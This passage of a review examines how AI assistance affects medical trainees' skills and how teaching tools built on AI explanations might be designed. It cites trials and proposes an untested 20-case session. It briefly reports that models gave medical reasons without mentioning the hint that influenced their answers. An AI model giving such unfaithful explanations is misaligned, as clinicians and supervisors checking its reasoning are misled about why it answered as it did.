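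The colonoscopy study doesn't firmly establish deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the two periods weren't randomised, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could have lowered the adenoma detection rate. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made the decline slightly larger, moving the odds ratio from 0.73 to 0.69. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

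Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the mark and looked less carefully on days without it. That would harm patients just as much, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

### Taking the AI away from less experienced doctors

In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, first without AI, then with it, and then after the doctors had stopped using it altogether. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began. The paper calls them endoscopists in training, but their average age was 41, so they were not new residents. The median dates of their colonoscopies in the first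 and last phases were well over a year apart.

The AI again pointed out growths without giving a diagnosis or a reason. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| The same doctors, if each had kept their original rate (calculated) | 31.9% | 32.5% | 35.8% |
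| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The top row looks as if the beginners kept more than half of their gain, but they kept almost none of it. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had found the fewest polyps from the start. The others therefore made up more of the total. The second row shows what this shift in numbers would have produced if nobody's detection rate had changed:

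$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\,r_i}{\sum_i n_i}=\frac{170.4}{476}\approx 35.8\%$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of colonoscopies that doctor $i$ did in the last phase and $r_i$ is that doctor's rate in the first phase. The actual rate was only half a point higher. Pedersen and colleagues' own analysis, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 between the first and last phases (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). With the AI on, by contrast, all seven beginners found polyps more often than before.

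The AI improved performance while it was in use but produced no detectable learning, although the researchers had expected the gain to last. They found no deskilling either, but the estimate is quite uncertain, with an interval that runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7.

The result can't rule out never-skilling. Doctors at this stage might be expected to improve over more than a year of practice, but these doctors did not measurably improve. The AI may have held them back, or they may have had little left to gain on this measure, as detection in the study did not differ significantly with time since a doctor's first colonoscopy. Settling this would require a comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI, which the study did not have.

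For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in Poland. The intervals overlap, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. The schedules might also matter, because the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked without it throughout the last phase and had time to return to their old habits.

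### A month of breast ultrasound

A trial in Ningbo, China, included a group that trained without AI. In *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System* (2024), Lyu, Zhang and colleagues randomly divided 12 first- and second-year residents into three groups of four. All of them had a day of teaching and a test, then spent 20 hours over the next month studying 100 ultrasound cases with access to the pathology results.

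The first group studied alone, using an expert's written description and BI-RADS category for each case. The second used the AI's output instead. The third went through the cases with experts for about three hours and spent the other 17 hours studying alone. Both tests had 50 cases, and residents earned two marks each time they chose the same BI-RADS category as the experts.

| Training | First test | Second test |
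|---|---|---|
| Self-study | 30 | 38 |
| AI-assisted study | 28 | 52 |
| Teaching by experts | 32 | 54 |

The AI outlined the lump and scored six features, such as its shape, its margin and any calcifications. Each range of scores corresponded to a term in the BI-RADS vocabulary. The AI also gave a category and a probability of cancer.

The scores suggest that residents took the second test without the AI, although the paper doesn't state this outright. The AI's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.625 to 0.850, while the AI group's agreement on the final category was only 0.412. Residents who could see the AI's output could have scored much higher by copying it.

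With four people per group, the averages are very uncertain. The AI group's 14-point lead over self-study has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24 points, calculated from the published spreads. The experts led the AI by 2 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points ahead to 9 behind. Lyu and colleagues describe the AI's effect as close to that of face-to-face teaching, but the trial is too small to establish that.

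The result is still some of the better evidence that an AI's explanation can teach. The self-study group already had the correct answers, so the AI can't have helped merely by supplying a label. Perhaps it helped because a numerical score for an irregular margin is easier to learn from than an expert's adjective. But the AI group also saw the category and the probability, and the trial did not test the feature scores separately. It is also unclear whether the AI group could read the experts' reports, which according to the paper came with all the study cases.

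The trial offers only limited reassurance about never-skilling. Residents who studied with the AI improved more than those who studied alone, but they used it to study cases with known answers, with no patients waiting for a report. Never-skilling is more likely when a busy resident lets the AI do part of the job. The second test also came at the end of the month of study, so the trial did not measure how long the gain lasted.

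The AI group's confidence rose faster than its skill. Average confidence went from 1.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, but the group's members still matched the experts in only about 26 of 50 cases.

### Longer training

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a multicentre randomised trial with radiology residents learning to diagnose thyroid nodules on ultrasound. The trial compared conventional training, specialty training and AI-assisted training over 18 months, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*. Both specialty training and AI-assisted training led to higher diagnostic accuracy than conventional training.

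Eighteen months is much longer than the month of study in Ningbo or the earlier trials of teaching with AI, which lasted from a single session to a few weeks. But the review doesn't specify what the AI displayed or whether residents took the final test without it, so it doesn't show that they learned anything they could use alone or that the explanations caused the gain. Specialty training also beat conventional training, which suggests that more focused teaching may have produced the gain, with or without an AI.

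Li and colleagues describe RADHawk, an AI that recommends relevant knowledge to residents while they report scans. Residents who used it finished each case 162 seconds faster than a comparison group, and their accuracy scores were 14% better. The researchers measured both at the end of a rotation, with the tool still available, so these results also reflect assisted performance. Li and colleagues conclude that the randomised training studies they reviewed measure test scores or immediate performance, not retention. They recommend that future trials test trainees on new cases without AI. They also want researchers to check whether gains in AI-supported performance last six to twelve months after training ends.

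### Eight residents with the AI still on

The study by Savardi and colleagues has "deskilling" in its title but did not follow anyone over time. Eight residents in Brescia, four in their first year and four in their third, scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They gave each of six lung zones a score from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 18. They read 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button and 50 with the AI always on screen. The AI displayed its score for each zone, its confidence and an explanatory map.

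Residents asked for the AI in 70% of cases when it was optional. Their errors were significantly smaller with AI, whether on demand or always on, than without it (p < 0.001). Agreement among the residents, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on demand and 0.813 with AI always on. Easier films don't explain these improvements, since expert radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets used with AI. But residents who consult the same AI will tend to agree whether or not they have learned anything.

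The study did not test residents later without the AI, so it did not measure upskilling or deskilling in the usual sense. Savardi and colleagues used "deskilling" for the more immediate problem of residents following the AI when it was badly wrong. When the AI's total was off by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew almost as fast as the AI's. When it was off by more than 3 points, the residents' errors levelled off, averaging 2.88 points with AI on demand and 2.75 with AI always on.

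The researchers call this resilience, and the residents did reject some absurd scores. But the researchers had set 2 points as the largest acceptable error, and by that standard the residents still did badly on these films. They also copied smaller mistakes, which are harder to notice, into their own scores. The study can't show how the residents would have scored the same films alone, because each film appeared in only one condition.

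The explanatory map probably contributed little. Most residents said they looked mainly at the scores and confidence values, and only one looked mainly at the map. The residents still rated the map 5 out of 7 for helping to build trust.

### What a year of questionnaires can show

Questionnaires are an easier way to follow students for a year. A survey might find that students who use AI more also report higher AI literacy and better critical thinking, but this self-reported association wouldn't establish that using AI improved either one. Curious students may both think more critically and try more new tools. Students who already understand AI may use it more because they find it easier.

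The questionnaires themselves can create a link. Some people rate themselves generously on everything. Suppose that this habit accounts for 30% of the variation in reported AI use and 30% of the variation in reported critical thinking, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between the answers is then

$$r=\frac{\text{variance due to generous self-rating}}{\text{total variance}}=0.3$$

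even though using AI has no effect on thinking. Repeating the survey would not remove the problem, because a generous rater in January is probably still generous in December. Critical thinking on a questionnaire is also some distance from diagnosing a patient correctly without help.

### Learning the model's errors

The Ningbo trial shows how a resident could learn an error from an AI. Its AI assessed each lump from a single ultrasound image, and Lyu and colleagues warn that different cross-sections of the same lump can lead to opposite diagnoses. They chose the largest cross-section to make the results more repeatable. Two senior radiologists reviewed the AI's descriptions beforehand, and every case came with its pathology result. These precautions left residents few errors to learn, but a resident using the same software in a clinic may have none of these safeguards.

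Researchers could test whether residents learn the AI's errors by giving AI-trained and self-taught residents cases on which the AI disagrees with the experts, with the AI switched off for both groups. If the AI-trained residents gave the AI's wrong answer more often, they probably learned the error from it. A more recent trial with ultrasound residents in Zhengzhou, *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course* (2026), uses the AI's differing outputs as teaching material for thyroid scans. Seeing the AI's answer change with the view gives residents a reason not to take any one answer as fact.

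## How should a teaching tool built on AI explanations be designed?

A teaching tool's designer decides when the AI's output appears, whether students learn the true diagnosis and which films they practise on. Researchers have rarely compared different versions of these choices in experiments with an AI. Most of the evidence comes from older experiments in which students learned from written cases, X-rays or electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), so applying it to AI explanations takes some guesswork.

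### Asking for the student's diagnosis first

In a commit-first design, students give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so they can't simply copy it. The closest evidence from medical education is in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* (Kok, van Geel and colleagues, 2017), a review of 81 papers. In one experiment it describes, students who diagnosed an X-ray and then listed its features outperformed students who listed the features first. A heatmap or a written list of findings gives students the features at the start, which puts them in roughly the same position as the group that did worse. The review also supports practice testing as a way to study, and a commit-first design makes each case a small test.

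Neither result involved an AI. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first led more people to defer to it completely, but none of the trials that later tested trainees without AI varied whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. Having trainees commit to an answer first is therefore a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that it improves learning from AI explanations.

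Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, describe software that would need little change to work this way. The learner reads a short history, views a child's ankle from three angles and chooses between definitely normal, probably normal, probably abnormal and definitely abnormal. Anyone who answers "abnormal" must also mark where the abnormality is. This step identifies students who say "fracture" because of a harmless shadow elsewhere on the film. The program shows an overlay on the abnormal region and the radiologist's full report only after the learner has answered.

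Students should have a lesson before they start practising. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training* (van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019), 103 third-year medical students practised on chest films either before or after an expert's lesson. In the final test, those who practised first caught about as many abnormal films as the others but wrongly flagged more normal ones. Within each case, students should still give their own answer before seeing the AI's explanation.

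### The correct diagnosis after every case

Students who never learn the true diagnosis can't tell a helpful explanation from a misleading one. Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues (2019), in *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve …*, measured the effect of giving students the correct diagnosis and nothing more. They gave 94 third-year students in Canada four written cases of jaundice, a yellowing of the skin with many causes. The students spent eight minutes explaining each case aloud to themselves and then wrote a diagnosis. One group received the correct diagnosis after each case, another received all four at the end, and a control group did word puzzles instead.

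A week later, all the students diagnosed new patients.

| Feedback during practice | New patients with the same four diseases |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis after each case | 90.7% |
| All four diagnoses at the end | 89.9% |
| None | 82.0% |

The groups did not differ significantly on patients whose jaundice had other causes. Trainees seem to learn little from feedback beyond the diseases in the practice set, so a session has to include every diagnosis it is meant to teach.

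The gain of 8.7 points was modest, equal to 0.7 marks out of 8, or about a third of a case at two marks per case. The feedback groups also had 90 seconds to review each case while the control group did puzzles, so part of the gain may come from seeing the cases again.

For people working with an AI, the main evidence on feedback comes from Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They re-analysed 74 studies with tasks that ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. Their outcome was synergy, which compares the person and AI together with whichever of them does better alone:

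$$g\approx\frac{\text{mean score of person with AI}-\text{mean score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Synergy can be negative even when the AI improves a person's score. Suppose a student scores 70 alone, an AI scores 80, and the student scores 77 with the AI's help. If the standard deviation is 10, synergy is −0.3 because the student's assisted score is three points below the AI's, although the student gained seven points.

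Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Studies that gave people explanations but no feedback had a synergy of −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11), while studies that gave them both had a synergy of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

That fits the trials in which explanations made wrong answers more persuasive, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Another limitation is that synergy measures performance with AI assistance. In the three studies with data on individual decisions, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to guide them. Students could learn to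 do that without getting better at reading films.

One study suggests that explanations can help even when students are given the right answers. Mac Aodha and colleagues gave all their learners correct labels, and those who also saw heatmaps did better on retinal scans. The Montreal students with an answer key gained nothing from Chester's maps, but Chester was a much weaker teaching tool.

### Making students explain the case themselves

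The students in the jaundice trial were using self-explanation, in which learners explain to themselves how the facts of a case fit together. In an earlier trial that Chamberland and colleagues describe, students who explained cases aloud did better on new cases a week later than students who solved the cases without explaining them. They improved only on topics they knew less well, and they received no feedback. In a later experiment, the benefit was larger when students then heard a junior resident explain the same case.

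Whether an explanation helps a student may depend on when the student sees it. Chamberland and colleagues cite research on worked examples in which added explanations reduced learning, likely because students stopped explaining once they could read a finished explanation. A fluent AI rationale could easily have the same effect, so a tool should hide it until the student has written a reason. The commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* similarly argues that students may benefit from working actively with an AI and gain little from its finished answers. It offers this as a possible explanation for conflicting results, which is weaker evidence than a direct test.

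Structured reflection, which Chamberland's co-author Sílvia Mamede has studied, is a more demanding technique. For each plausible diagnosis, the student lists the findings that support it, those that count against it and those that should be present but aren't. Heatmaps rarely show the last two, so this exercise could fill that gap. None of the trials that tested trainees without AI required structured reflection or self-explanation, so the case for using either alongside AI comes entirely from medical education.

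One sentence of reasoning per case is probably enough to make students think and to reveal most of the lucky guesses. Writing out reasons takes time, and *Guessing right* found faulty reasoning behind only 7% of students' correct diagnoses.

The feedback can then include the cause of a sign. In another experiment in the review by Kok and colleagues, students who learned why a disease produces its X-ray features did better than students given lists of those features. For fluid around the lung, a good explanation would be that fluid collects at the lowest point and fills the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. The label "blunted angle" leaves this out. Language models can write causal explanations easily, but a radiologist needs to check them.

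### Choosing and ordering the cases

Textbooks usually present several examples of one disease before moving to the next, although patients don't arrive in that order. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Hatala, Brooks and Norman, 2003) compared grouped and mixed practice among 66 first-year medical students learning to read ECGs. All had the same lesson and the same 12 practice ECGs. Half practised on each diagnosis right after learning about it. The others practised at the end, with the diagnoses mixed, and compared one ECG with the next. On a test of six new ECGs straight afterwards, students scored 47% after mixed practice and 30% after grouped practice, a difference of about one ECG.

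Hatala and colleagues assigned whole teaching sessions to each method rather than randomising individual students, and they didn't test whether the benefit lasted. A later trial by Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017), *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, found the opposite after teaching 80 first-year students at the same university to recognise normal ECGs and 18 abnormal patterns. On a test at least two weeks after the course, students who had practised one diagnosis at a time scored 34%, while those who had practised a mix of diagnoses scored 24%.

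Only 51 students took that test, and both groups did badly. With so many diagnoses and only two or three practice examples of each, they may never have learned the patterns well enough to compare them. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that mixing helps only after students have some grasp of the material. A tool could cover a small number of diagnoses, starting with a few grouped examples and then mixing them. In the same trial, students taught in three weekly sessions scored 34%, against 24% for those taught in one day, which is a good reason to spread a course out.

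AI could supply closer contrasts than a teaching file can, such as matched pairs of altered images, but no trial has used these contrasts to compare mixed and grouped practice.

The share of normal films matters because students learn what to expect as well as what to look for. Suppose a faint line near the top of the lung is three times as common in collapsed lungs as in healthy ones. As with sun damage around skin lesions, what the line means depends on how common the disease is:

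| Share of films with a collapsed lung | Chance of a collapsed lung when the line is present |
|---|---|
| 70% | 88% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 5% | 14% |

Students who practise on the first set have good reason to call the line a collapsed lung, but they would raise many false alarms if they did the same with the third. Van Geel and colleagues found this trade-off in a trial where students trained on either 30% or 70% normal films. In the test, the 30% group caught more abnormal films, and the 70% group correctly passed more normal ones. Because the mix affects which mistakes students make, a teacher should choose it based on which mistake would do more harm.

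Boutis and colleagues cite an experiment by Martin Pusic's team in which the best mix of practice films was 50% to 70% abnormal. Students who practiced with more normal films than that missed more fractures. But even a mix that is 30% to 50% normal has far more normal films than most teaching files. Boutis and colleagues also found that some normal ankles were among the hardest films in their collection, especially in younger children, whose bones are still forming. The review *What works in radiology education for medical students* adds that placing normal and diseased films side by side can help students who have become too ready to see disease.

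Some tools, such as HipGuide, show a heatmap only on abnormal films, so students get no explanation for the normal films that make up much of their practice. For normal films, the tool could show a short text describing a normal feature, such as an unbroken bone edge.

Training on a mix of films may work better than concentrating on those that students find difficult. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, with people who had no medical training. Participants judged whether each hip was broken and learned at once whether they were right. After a mistake, they saw the film again, with arrows on any fracture. Those who trained on 248 presentations of hard films did worse afterwards than those who trained on 200 films of all kinds. Repeating a set of 320 films worked about as well as showing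 640 different ones.

That training used no AI and took less than an hour. The researchers estimated that the best five learners in a group would match board-certified radiologists on this one task after about 1,100 films, though the average learner never caught up even with residents. A tool with heatmaps should have to outperform this simpler training, which relied on known answers and a few arrows.

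### Showing students where to look

The nearest human equivalent of a heatmap is a recording of where someone else looked. For *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules*, Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) recorded people's gaze as they searched chest X-rays for nodules (small lumps), then replayed it as a moving circle. Other participants watched the replay for 20 seconds before marking nodules. Both first-year radiography students and experienced radiographers identified nodules better after watching the replay than after viewing the X-ray without it for 20 seconds.

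In a second experiment, only the students benefited. Eye movements recorded on unrelated pictures didn't help, even though participants believed they were an expert's, so the benefit depended on where the circle went. The first experiment had found no significant difference between replaying an expert's gaze and a beginner's. The beginner had also looked at many of the nodules, but hadn't always recognised them. A rough guide to suspicious places can apparently help a student if it covers the right places, but heatmaps often miss them.

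A gaze recording doesn't reveal the diagnosis, because people also look at suspicious spots on healthy films. A designer could get the same effect by marking one or two places worth checking on every film, including normal ones, and letting the student decide what each place shows.

Beginners need to learn to recognize abnormalities as well as locate them. Litchfield and colleagues cite research in which readers had looked directly at about 70% of the nodules they missed and then dismissed them. Beginners do make more search errors than experts, so they have more to gain from a map that shows where to look.

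The gaze experiments measured performance just after the replay, while the guidance was still fresh. Similar guidance can also produce learning. Some students watched patient videos in which everything was blurred except where an expert had looked, while others saw a circle around the same spot. The students who saw the blurred videos later interpreted new videos better without guidance. The usual heatmap puts a patch of colour over the detail that the student needs to see. An AI map could instead dim the rest of the film and leave the sign uncovered.

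### Withdrawing the help

Help that supports beginners can hinder them later, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements* reports that, in an earlier study, experts did worse on wrist fractures after they saw feedback on their own gaze. This finding and the second gaze experiment suggest that a tool should remove its maps as students improve.

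The evidence doesn't show how to withdraw the AI, because none of these studies compared gradual withdrawal, known as fading, with stopping all at once. In the second lung-nodule experiment, He and colleagues removed the AI abruptly after 15 scans, and the trainees still did well on the next 15. In the colonoscopy study, less experienced doctors in Norway had AI throughout one phase and kept almost no gain when that phase ended. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether fading would have helped.

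If a tool withdraws its help over time, the student's performance is a better trigger than the number of cases completed. For instance, the software could hide the map once a student has marked the right spot in four of the last five abnormal films, and bring it back after repeated misses.

### Showing wrong answers on purpose

A teacher can also include wrong AI outputs and ask students to accept, amend or reject each one. This gives students practice at catching errors, but they may also learn the errors. The best evidence on that risk comes from studies of worked examples, which set out a patient's case, the reasoning steps and the final diagnosis.

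Kopp and colleagues (2009), in *Case-based learning with worked examples fosters medical students' diagnostic competence*, gave 124 medical students six worked examples about an overactive thyroid. Half the students received examples that contained mistakes. Within each group, half received only the correct result as feedback, and the other half received a fuller explanation.

Students did best on strategic knowledge, which means knowing what to do next with a patient, when mistakes came with full explanations. When the feedback gave only the correct result, the mistakes impaired learning. An earlier trial on high blood pressure by Kopp, Stark and Fischer found the same pattern. For an AI tool, the message "The AI was wrong; the lung is normal" is therefore probably not enough. The student also needs to know why the AI's explanation was wrong and which detail should have raised doubt.

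More exercises on each error don't necessarily help. *Effects of problem-solving procedures in error-based learning* (2017) describes an experiment that added either multiple-choice questions or prompts to analyse the mistakes. Students learned most from the examples alone, apparently because the extra tasks overloaded them. Training in analysing mistakes may change this. In *Learning from errors*, Chinese medical students who had such training did better on both immediate and delayed tests, although the subject was statistics.

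None of these experiments used AI output, and an AI's mistakes may be harder to learn from. A real AI error often comes with a confidently worded explanation, and students don't know which outputs are wrong. A session with planted errors should therefore be tested against the same session without them before a medical school adopts it.

### Training, warnings and supervision

A course on the limits of AI isn't a sufficient safeguard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the full results of the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Their course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and half of them were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

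Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't rule out that it helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from flawed advice.

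A warning at the moment of decision may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Each rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

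The traffic light gave physicians a second opinion on each case, not just a reminder to be careful. The errors in the trial may have been unusually easy to catch, because the researchers had inserted them and the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. On real cases, models sometimes do make the same mistake, and the light could then turn green for a wrong answer. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

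Another drawback of a traffic light is that students can rely on it instead of learning to judge for themselves when to be suspicious. A teaching tool might show the light early on and then remove it, but the trial measured performance only while the warnings were visible.

Students can't easily judge whether an AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's strengths and limits, then worked on a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so the ratings reflected whether a student had changed the ranking, not whether the change was right.

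The exercise covered one case and had no comparison group that reconsidered it without AI, so some students might have changed their rankings anyway. But because the students had committed to a ranking first, their teachers could see who had been misled. A tool that keeps this record could show students how often changing their minds had been a mistake. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such cases, though they didn't test what it adds.

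Supervisors on a hospital ward often have no answer key. For them, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, review ways to supervise trainees who use AI. One of the risks they discuss is "mis-skilling", their term for learning an AI's errors. The associated framework is DEFT-AI, which UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* describes as a model for supervising both a learner's thinking and their use of AI. AAAAI (2026), the American academy of allergy specialists, sets out the steps for supervisors:

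| Step | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Asks the trainee to reason aloud and to say which AI tools and prompts they used |
| Evidence | Asks what supports or contradicts the diagnosis, and how the trainee checked the AI |
| Feedback | Helps the trainee reflect on what to improve |
| Teaching | Reinforces evidence-based medicine and knowledge of AI |

This is expert advice in a review article, and it usefully makes the trainee's use of AI visible. AAAAI's example of the last step, asking the AI to explain its reasoning, needs care because Afolabi and colleagues found that models often gave medical reasons without mentioning the hint that had influenced their answers. A supervisor should therefore check the explanation against the patient's findings.

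### A worked session with 20 cases

The session below applies this evidence to third-year medical students learning to distinguish a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and a normal chest film. **It is an illustration that nobody has tested.** The numbers are choices within the ranges the studies support.

Students start with a 15-minute lesson that covers the normal film and then explains why each disease changes it. They then work through 20 films with diagnoses confirmed by a CT scan or later follow-up.

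| Cases | Films | AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2 collapsed lungs, 2 with fluid, 2 normal, grouped by diagnosis | None |
| 7–16 | 3 collapsed lungs, 2 with fluid, 5 normal, in mixed order | Right on 7, wrong on 3 |
| 17–20 | 1 collapsed lung, 1 with fluid, 2 normal, in mixed order | None |

The set has 11 abnormal films and 9 normal ones. Students get no AI advice on the first six because they can't yet judge it. They see explanations for those six only after seeing the true diagnosis, and a radiologist has checked each explanation.

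The wrong outputs, in cases 8, 11 and 15, are real mistakes by the model. An early mistake matters because a long run of correct advice may build too much trust, as it probably did for the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study. In case 8, the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung when the lung has fully expanded again but a chest drain is still in place. In case 11, it misses a slightly collapsed lung in a patient with no drain, and in case 15 it misses a little fluid. The teacher tells the class beforehand that the session contains more errors than the model normally makes.

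Each case follows the same order:

| What appears on the screen | What the student does |
|---|---|
| The plain film and a one-line history | Chooses a diagnosis, marks the sign and rates confidence |
| The same film | Writes one sentence giving a reason |
| In cases 7–16, the AI's diagnosis and written reason, with a map if it reports disease | Accepts, amends or rejects the diagnosis |
| The true diagnosis, a radiologist's outline, the cause of the sign and a normal film for comparison | Compares the films, with no further task |

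In case 11, for example, a student might mark a thin line near the top of the lung and answer "collapsed lung". The AI then labels the film normal, gives clear lungs as its reason and shows no map. Whatever the student decides, the feedback outlines the line and explains that the lung's fine markings stop there because air has pushed the lung away from the chest wall. It adds that the AI's reason was wrong because it didn't account for the missing markings, and that a film without a map isn't necessarily normal.

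Practice takes about 51 minutes, with about 2.5 minutes for each of the first six cases, 3 for each of the next ten and 1.5 for each of the last four. A student who copied the AI on cases 7 to 16 would get 7 of those 10 right, but would then have no help with the last four.

A week later, the students read 40 new films without AI or feedback: 24 normal, 8 with a collapsed lung and 8 with fluid. Four of the normal films show a drain beside a fully expanded lung, and four of the films with a collapsed lung show no drain. A randomly assigned comparison group studies the same 20 films with the same feedback, but looks at the plain film again for as long as the first group considers the AI's advice.

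If scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 63 students per group:

$$n=\frac{15.7}{(5/10)^2}\approx 63$$

The 63 students who see the AI each get three wrong outputs, so together they make 189 decisions about bad advice. If their first answer is right in 60% of these, about 113 decisions can count towards the over-reliance rate. That is enough for a useful class average, but each student has at most three chances to be misled, so students shouldn't get personal scores.

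The films with drains need a separate analysis. The AI group might do better overall but more often mistake an expanded lung for a collapsed one when a drain is present. In that case, the session would have taught students the model's shortcut along with the disease, and the teacher would need to rewrite the feedback on case 8 or drop the case.
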